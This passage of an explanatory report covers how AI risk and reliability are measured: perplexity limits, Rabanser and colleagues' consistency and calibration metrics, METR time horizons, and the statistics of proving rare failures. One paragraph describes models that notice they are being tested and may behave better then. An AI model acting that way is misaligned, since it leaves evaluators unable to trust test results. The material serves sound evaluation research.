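Even with an agreed limit, test results may be too imprecise to tell whether a model exceeds it. The range from the novice trial, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both limits, a 10% increase and a doubling. The trial therefore could not have shown whether the mid-2025 models exceeded either one, even if success at the laboratory tasks were equivalent to success in an attack.

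This is why Koessler and colleagues would not yet let risk estimates alone decide a release. The calculation is still useful because it requires developers to state their assumptions. If two people disagree because one thinks there are twenty groups and the other thinks there are two, they can see that from the calculation, but not from a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

### One measure for every developer

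Thresholds for particular dangers also miss dangers that no one has thought of, and each company defines its thresholds differently. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for more general limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability.

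OpenAI's proposed limits on AI capability could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that it did not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

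OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it N tokens of text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

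perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. The loss, which OpenAI publishes, is the logarithm of perplexity, so perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As it fell, the models became fluent in conversation, then expert in cybersecurity, and most recently able to solve open problems in mathematics.

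The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using this measure across the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity needs no answer key, and it has kept tracking progress while benchmarks have saturated. It might also warn of dangers nobody has a test for. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. A biology test cannot detect a danger unrelated to biology, but a general limit on perplexity would at least make developers pause and investigate.

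Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, however. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰ to a passage. If one splits it into 100 tokens, it has in effect given each token a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into 200 tokens, the probability per token is 1/2 and its perplexity is 2. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look better, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment was easy. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that differences in training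 methods and data also affect the scores.

A more serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) scores them at 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also had similar losses. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in those years.

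Ivanov tried to measure the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The analysis used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov acknowledges that this is a big assumption. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would also presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

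Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The two in Lorica's summary are that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since it would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements."

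Perplexity is also only loosely connected to harm. If two models had the same loss but only one had seen research on viruses in training, they could differ enormously in how much they would help a weapon-maker, and their perplexity on general text would barely show it. Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit, because the published curve compares models only with earlier models. It therefore seems more useful for deciding when to investigate a model than for judging its risk. If a new model's loss falls sharply, its developer has good reason to test it more widely before using it, even if no one can yet say what to look for.

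### Dangerous models and useful ones

A company deciding whether to use an AI system learns very little from any of these thresholds. GPT-6 Astra crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, yet it did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed below Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, but that result doesn't help a clinic decide whether to trust it with prescriptions.

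Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the most a model can do. Testers may remove its safeguards, give it expert help and let it try repeatedly. An employer, however, needs to know how the version on sale will perform in ordinary use. The tested version and the one on sale can differ a good deal. For example, OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with a special level of access that ordinary customers do not have.

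Crossing a danger threshold can make a system less dependable at its job. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company runs the model through its own software, the task stops. A business that wants Astra to process its accounts overnight would have to test it with those checks switched on.

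Defenders of the frameworks would respond to this criticism by saying that the thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards in time, not to certify that a model is ready for a job. The thresholds have had some success at this. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and OpenAI delayed Astra while it worked on protections. The ambiguity of the tests also does less damage if a developer adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger.

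The reply is fair if everyone reads the results the same way. When a developer says its model is safe to release under its framework, it means that it considers the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. A hospital may take "safe" to cover wrong doses and missed diagnoses, which the developer may not have tested for.

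## How is reliability measured?

A clinic or an employer needs to know how an AI system will behave on an ordinary working day, which average scores and danger thresholds don't show. To find out, a tester can run the same task several times, reword the instructions, break a tool the system depends on, and ask the system how confident it is in each result. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University turned checks like these into 12 measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

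One group of researchers divides reliability into four parts, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They use "safety" to mean only how much harm failures do, and they leave out deliberate attacks.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition does not yet suit general-purpose agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what mix of tasks an agent will face. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. The problem is smaller for a deployment decision, which already specifies the work and the conditions. A clinic that wants a system only to renew prescriptions could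 define what counts as a failed renewal and estimate how often each kind of request arrives.

### Two agents that score 90%

Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 90%. Agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding at any task each time it tries, while Agent B always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest.

Repeated attempts reveal the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For Agent A, with five attempts:

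pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ = 59%

For Agent B, both figures are 90%, because trying a task again never changes the result.

Outcome consistency expresses the difference in a single number. Testers run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeeded. Then:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A's consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and Agent B's is 1. Measuring with only a few runs tends to overstate an erratic agent's consistency. With five runs per task, Agent A's measured consistency would average about 0.71.

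Agent B is easier to deploy for most high-stakes work because its failures are predictable. An operator can give the tasks it fails, such as invoices in foreign currencies, to a person, but any of Agent A's tasks might go wrong. If a patient needed the same renewal five months in a row, Agent A would have a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong. Agent B would get all five right or all five wrong, and a test beforehand would show which.

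Agent A has an advantage when mistakes are harmless and easy to spot. A programmer with good automatic tests could run it until the code passed, and would almost never need a sixth attempt. If its errors were independent, the majority answer from five runs would be right 99.1% of the time. Repeated runs don't help Agent B. But an agent that issues a refund or deletes a file has acted before anyone can compare five attempts, so pass^k is usually the better measure for unattended work.

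Some newer benchmarks publish both an average score and a pass^k score. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that collects such results from 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro averaged about 78% on TaxBench, a test of real tax work, with a pass^5 of about 29%. On a test of customer support at a simulated bank, GPT-5.5 averaged about 37%, with a pass^4 of about 21%.

The bank result is worse on average, but its failures are more concentrated in particular tasks. If they had been spread evenly, like Agent A's, pass^4 would have been 0.37⁴, or about 2%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have succeeded at some tasks almost every time. The tax result matches Agent A's pattern, because its pass^5 of 29% equals 0.78⁵, the lowest possible with that average. Unless the testers calculated pass^5 from the average, almost any of the tax tasks could go wrong on any attempt.

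### Reworded requests and stated confidence

Customers do not all phrase a request the same way. To measure how much this matters, Rabanser and colleagues compare accuracy on the original instructions with accuracy on paraphrases that mean the same thing:

prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on originals, up to a maximum of 1

One measure of reliability is an agent's success rate on paraphrased requests divided by its success rate on the original requests. An agent that books the right flight for 80% of the original requests but only 60% of the paraphrases scores 0.75. Similar ratios measure how well an agent handles tool failures or changes in data format, such as a different way of writing dates.

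For predictability, the agent reports its confidence after each task. Testers put tasks with similar confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence, c, with its success rate, s. If a group contains n of the N tasks:

calibration = 1 − the sum over all groups of (n/N) × |s − c|

The paper describes a hypothetical software team that lets an agent block changes to its code whenever the agent is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. After a month, the team discovers that reports with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. If all the reports were in that group, calibration would be 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, and the team would have blocked dozens of sound changes.

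Good calibration is not enough to identify the failures, though. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue as to which 30% went wrong. Discrimination measures whether it does. Testers pair every successful task with every failed one, and then:

discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

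A discrimination score of 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure, and random confidence would score about 0.5. A clinic that wants doctors to check only the doubtful cases needs an agent with good discrimination. The agent could even be overconfident, as long as its least confident answers were the ones most likely to be wrong.

The predictability score is a Brier score, which combines the two qualities. It equals 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

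### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks a rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account, and on how serious the violations are. A minor violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most serious violation counts.

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight in those tasks)

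Overall reliability is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. If safety were a fourth equal part, an agent that began to commit severe violations in 1% of tasks would lose 0.01 on safety but only 0.0025 overall. Slightly steadier use of computing time, which is part of the consistency score, could offset that loss. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that gains elsewhere cannot make up for any decline in it.

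This keeps the safety score separate from the other scores, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a severe violation in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in four out of 100. The weights treat a severe violation, such as deleting a company's database, as only four times as bad as a minor one. Someone approving an agent would need to see how often it commits each grade of violation, which the paper reports separately.

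The reliability measures are designed to be independent of accuracy, so a useless agent can score well on some of them. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and if it always reports zero confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated. Reliability scores therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy scores.

### Results for 15 models

The experiment used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. The experiment used 26 of these tasks.

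The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026, and each attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and fragments like those in real messages. The researchers also injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the tool calls and changed data formats. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for violations.

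Accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. This may be because a customer-service agent, as in tau-bench, has a short list of permitted actions, while an agent searching the open web, as in GAIA, can go wrong in many more ways.

Calibration and rule-keeping improved the most. Recent models' confidence, especially that of Claude models, was closer to their success rates, although even the newest models were overconfident on tau-bench. Recent models also broke far fewer rules, but the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, the paper's charts show medium or severe violations in 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. At those rates, an airline could hardly let either agent handle refunds unsupervised.

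Consistency and discrimination lagged behind. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a problem and don't always choose the same one.

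Discrimination improved somewhat on tau-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, setting aside the least confident results hardly raised accuracy for any model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better. A recent model may therefore estimate its overall success rate quite well while its confidence on a particular task does little to indicate whether it will fail.

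Nearly all the models coped with faulty tools and changed formats, but rewording the question caused large drops in accuracy for several of them on GAIA. Faulty tools may have done less damage partly because the fault test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing program retries a faulty call up to three times before passing on an error, and with the probabilities it uses, only about 2% of calls end in an error the agent has to handle.

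The experiment also shows how wrong answer keys distort reliability scores. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they compared this clean set with the full one, accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, and calibration was better too. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key marks its correct answer wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, as expected, because a wrong key is wrong in the same way on every run. Removing the faulty tasks left a very small test, in which each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

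Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The study's two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software setup per benchmark. GPT-4o may have misjudged some violations. Turning off randomness may have made some models look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings.

The results are also slightly old. The newest model in the experiment is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so it does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Princeton University's *HAL*, the project whose software ran the tests, has paused adding new models to its main leaderboard. Newer models may have closed part of the gap between accuracy and reliability.

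### Time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures reliability by the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, though the agent usually works several times faster.

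METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, t:

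chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, compares METR's two figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. An employer who could accept one failure in five, but not one in two, would have had to limit GPT-5 to tasks less than a fifth as long.

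GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

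A clinic would want a success rate well above 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks had wrong answer keys, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

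The two published figures for GPT-5 imply a value of about 0.81 for b. Extending the curve with that value gives a rough horizon of 9 minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%, though the formula may not hold for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. If that is right, cutting a half-hour job into two-minute pieces would not make an agent much more dependable on each piece.

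The horizons are also uncertain because people work at different speeds. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3. The time horizons take to double barely changed in any version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model can do a 30-minute job.

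An agent with a 50% success rate can also show both kinds of failure, Agent A's and Agent B's. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks is therefore at least 0.67, whereas an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0. An employer could learn to avoid the tasks GPT-5 always fails, but not its occasional failures in the mixed group.

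Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

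Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data to compare horizons at 80% success. Projecting METR's results forward to the best models of September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because 26.7 hours is a projection beyond the range METR can measure and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, it suggests that agents that finish almost half of jobs lasting several hours may reach 80% success only on jobs lasting minutes.

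### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Measuring accuracy and waiting for it to rise may not be enough to establish reliability. A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence, but one that still makes errors can also be inconsistent or overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic work. Researchers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so even the best models will always fail on some tests. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do.

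The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. An agent with an average accuracy of 50% can have any outcome consistency from 0 to 1. At 90% the lowest possible value is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96, so an agent's behavior can vary much less well before its accuracy is perfect. METR's trends also support the objection, because as models improve, they complete four times out of five the tasks they used to complete half the time. Renewing a prescription gets no harder when a better model comes out, so the supply of harder benchmarks doesn't matter much to a clinic either.

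High accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence of robustness, because the benchmark holds the conditions fixed. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes HiL-Bench, which removes information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent notices and asks for it. With complete information, models solved about 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved only 4% to 24%. The lower figures would matter far more to a clinic whose patients forget to mention a second drug.

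Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm errors do. An agent that is 99% accurate has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake, and its score would be the same whether its mistakes were misspelled names or fatal doses. Severe errors may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

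## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

Suppose a clinic tests an AI system on 300 prescription renewals and finds no mistakes. The system may be almost perfect, or it may get one renewal in 200 wrong and have passed by luck. A system with that error rate would pass the test 22% of the time. To interpret this result, the clinic has to work out how high the error rate could be while still giving the system a reasonable chance of passing.

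### The rule of three

Let p be the system's failure rate, and suppose that the cases are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which:

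(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded to the nearest whole number. Testing 300 cases without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, and testing 3,000 without a failure supports one below 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence limit. It means that a system with a higher true failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. A tester who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, and one who accepts 90% can use 2.3. A single failure increases the number of cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 100, at 95% confidence, from 299 to 473.

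Even a failure rate of 1 in 100 may be far too high. A service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year could make 1,000 mistakes and still be within that limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests of whether models produce harmful answers. One widely used set has 520 prompts, so a test with no harmful answers supports a harmful-answer rate below about 0.57%. That is useful for common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. If someone thinks a model's rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, 520 harmless answers should lower their belief in the 1 in 1,000 rate only from 50% to about 44%.

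### Miles without a death

The same calculation works for driving if each mile counts as a case. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no worse:

miles = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

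A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A car would have to be much safer than a human driver to have a good chance of passing the test, which means driving 275 million miles without a death. Human driving leads to three deaths on average over that distance, so a car that was exactly as safe would pass only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times as safe.

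Showing that a car is better than people usually takes far more driving, because deaths will occur and the test has to detect a difference between two small rates. Suppose a car is 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human driving would lead to about 54 deaths and the car to about 43. Chance alone typically moves the car's count up or down by about 6.6, the square root of 43, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence. The car would still have only an even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, Kalra and Paddock use:

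miles = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − a))²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and a is the car's. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing. The answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. If the car is only 5% safer, the answer rises to 215 billion miles.

These figures are based on a fixed, known death rate for human drivers, but that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for that uncertainty would take even more driving. Kalra and Paddock note that if the cars were actually better than human drivers, fewer miles might be enough to meet a weaker requirement, that the cars be no more than a small agreed amount worse.

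### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries set targets far stricter than the human death rate on the roads. In civil aviation, the usual target for a critical system is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

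IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system that may sit idle for years, the standard limits the chance of a dangerous failure each time the equipment is needed, or "per demand." For equipment in constant use, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The number of clean tests in the table is calculated with the 3/n rule.

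| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

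A failure target means little without its unit. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a probability of 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but don't say whether that is per demand or per hour. Per demand, it is the strictest end of the SIL 4 range, but per hour it would barely reach SIL 1.

A laboratory could run 30,000 demands, but 300 million hours is about 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a harder case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

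Fixing bugs found during testing does not close the gap. Common faults appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean run says about the future if nobody has any other evidence about the program. After t hours without a failure:

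chance of another s hours without a failure = t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

Aviation's numerical target therefore excluded software faults, and certifiers relied on strict development practices instead. Some engineers consider this sensible because nobody can test whether software meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) disagree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable result and there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would rather state how confident anyone can be that a system meets the target, even if that confidence is embarrassingly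 low. Society could then openly accept a looser target or decide not to use the system.

### Assumptions that AI systems break

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the system stays the same after testing. These assumptions can fail for conventional software too, but they fail particularly easily for language models.

Engineers call the mix of requests that a system receives in use its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats this profile as part of the stated conditions in the engineering definition of reliability. If the test cases don't match the profile, the limit can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose the clinic's 300 clean renewals included 270 routine cases and 30 complicated ones. The 30 clean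 cases cannot rule out a failure rate of 9.5% on complicated renewals. If complicated renewals make up half of real requests, the overall failure rate could be almost 4.8%, nearly five times the original limit.

Repeated test runs provide less evidence that failures are rare when the runs are not independent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read official web pages and list a chemical's hazards. The researchers ran three models ten times each on nine substances. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, which would support a failure rate below 3.3% if the runs were independent. But a model that reads a page correctly once will probably read it correctly again. If only the nine substances count, the limit is 28%. The researchers' own method, which also uses prior assumptions, gave an estimate with an upper end of 3.6% when they counted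 runs and 33.5% when they counted substances.

When an agent has memory, a mistake in one task can cause failures in the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session.

Strictly speaking, an update resets n to zero, because all the clean cases came from the old version. A buyer may not notice the change. Tunctürk and colleagues, for instance, requested "gpt-5-mini" without specifying a dated version, so someone repeating the experiment later could get a different model under the same name.

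The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models write in their output that they are being tested, and a model that can detect a test might behave better during it. In that case, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions only, and more tests of the same kind won't show how often the model fails in use. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when tested, 3,000 tests without a failure give no reason to lower that figure, because such a model would also have passed them all.

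### Agents that can try again

Developers who test for dangerous abilities want the agent to fail. They often divide a long task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, into milestones and start the agent at each one. If it fails every time, the result is evidence about single attempts, but a deployed agent may be able to try repeatedly.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a task has four milestones and an agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, this record is still compatible with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone. An agent with that chance at each milestone would pass all four in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

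If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task stays below 1 in 100 for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit falls to 10 attempts. The test results are the same in both cases, so a developer who relies on them must know whether the agent can save its work. The developer also has to assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never rises above the level in the tests. An agent that learned from its failures would violate that assumption.

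### What can stand in for volume

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more cases. By 2020, the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). If a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one, 10 billion would be 36 times the 275 million that RAND calculated. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once computers can run huge numbers of tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are correct. Simulated patients in the Oxford chatbot study did much better than real people, so adding more of them would only have narrowed the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

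Testers can also choose cases that are much more likely to expose a fault. Kaur gives the example of a test that provokes a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts, all without a harmful answer, to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

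This efficiency depends on knowing the 90% and the 10%, which Kaur made up for illustration. If the test also broke 85% of safe models, a clean result would mean very little. Testers also can't use hard cases to estimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use unless they know how common such cases are.

Testers can also substitute less severe events, which are more frequent. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show a crash rate no worse than theirs. For injuries, the figure is 3.9 million. But drawing conclusions about deaths requires assuming that the car's crashes are as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. A car that crashed half as often would have just as many fatal crashes per mile if each crash were twice as likely to be fatal.

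Developers also count how often a human has to take over from the car. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable as evidence of safety. If engineers fix minor faults that often require a takeover, the count will fall even if rare, fatal faults remain.

Researchers have tried to predict rare language model failures from how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), for example, estimates the chance of a bad output for each test query, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries. This can warn of failures even when no bad output has appeared, but it works only if the pattern continues beyond the data and future queries resemble past ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 queries, using 30% to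 predict the risk in the other 70%. But the split was random and the queries were paraphrases of only 309 requests, so the experiment couldn't show how well the method handles new kinds of request.

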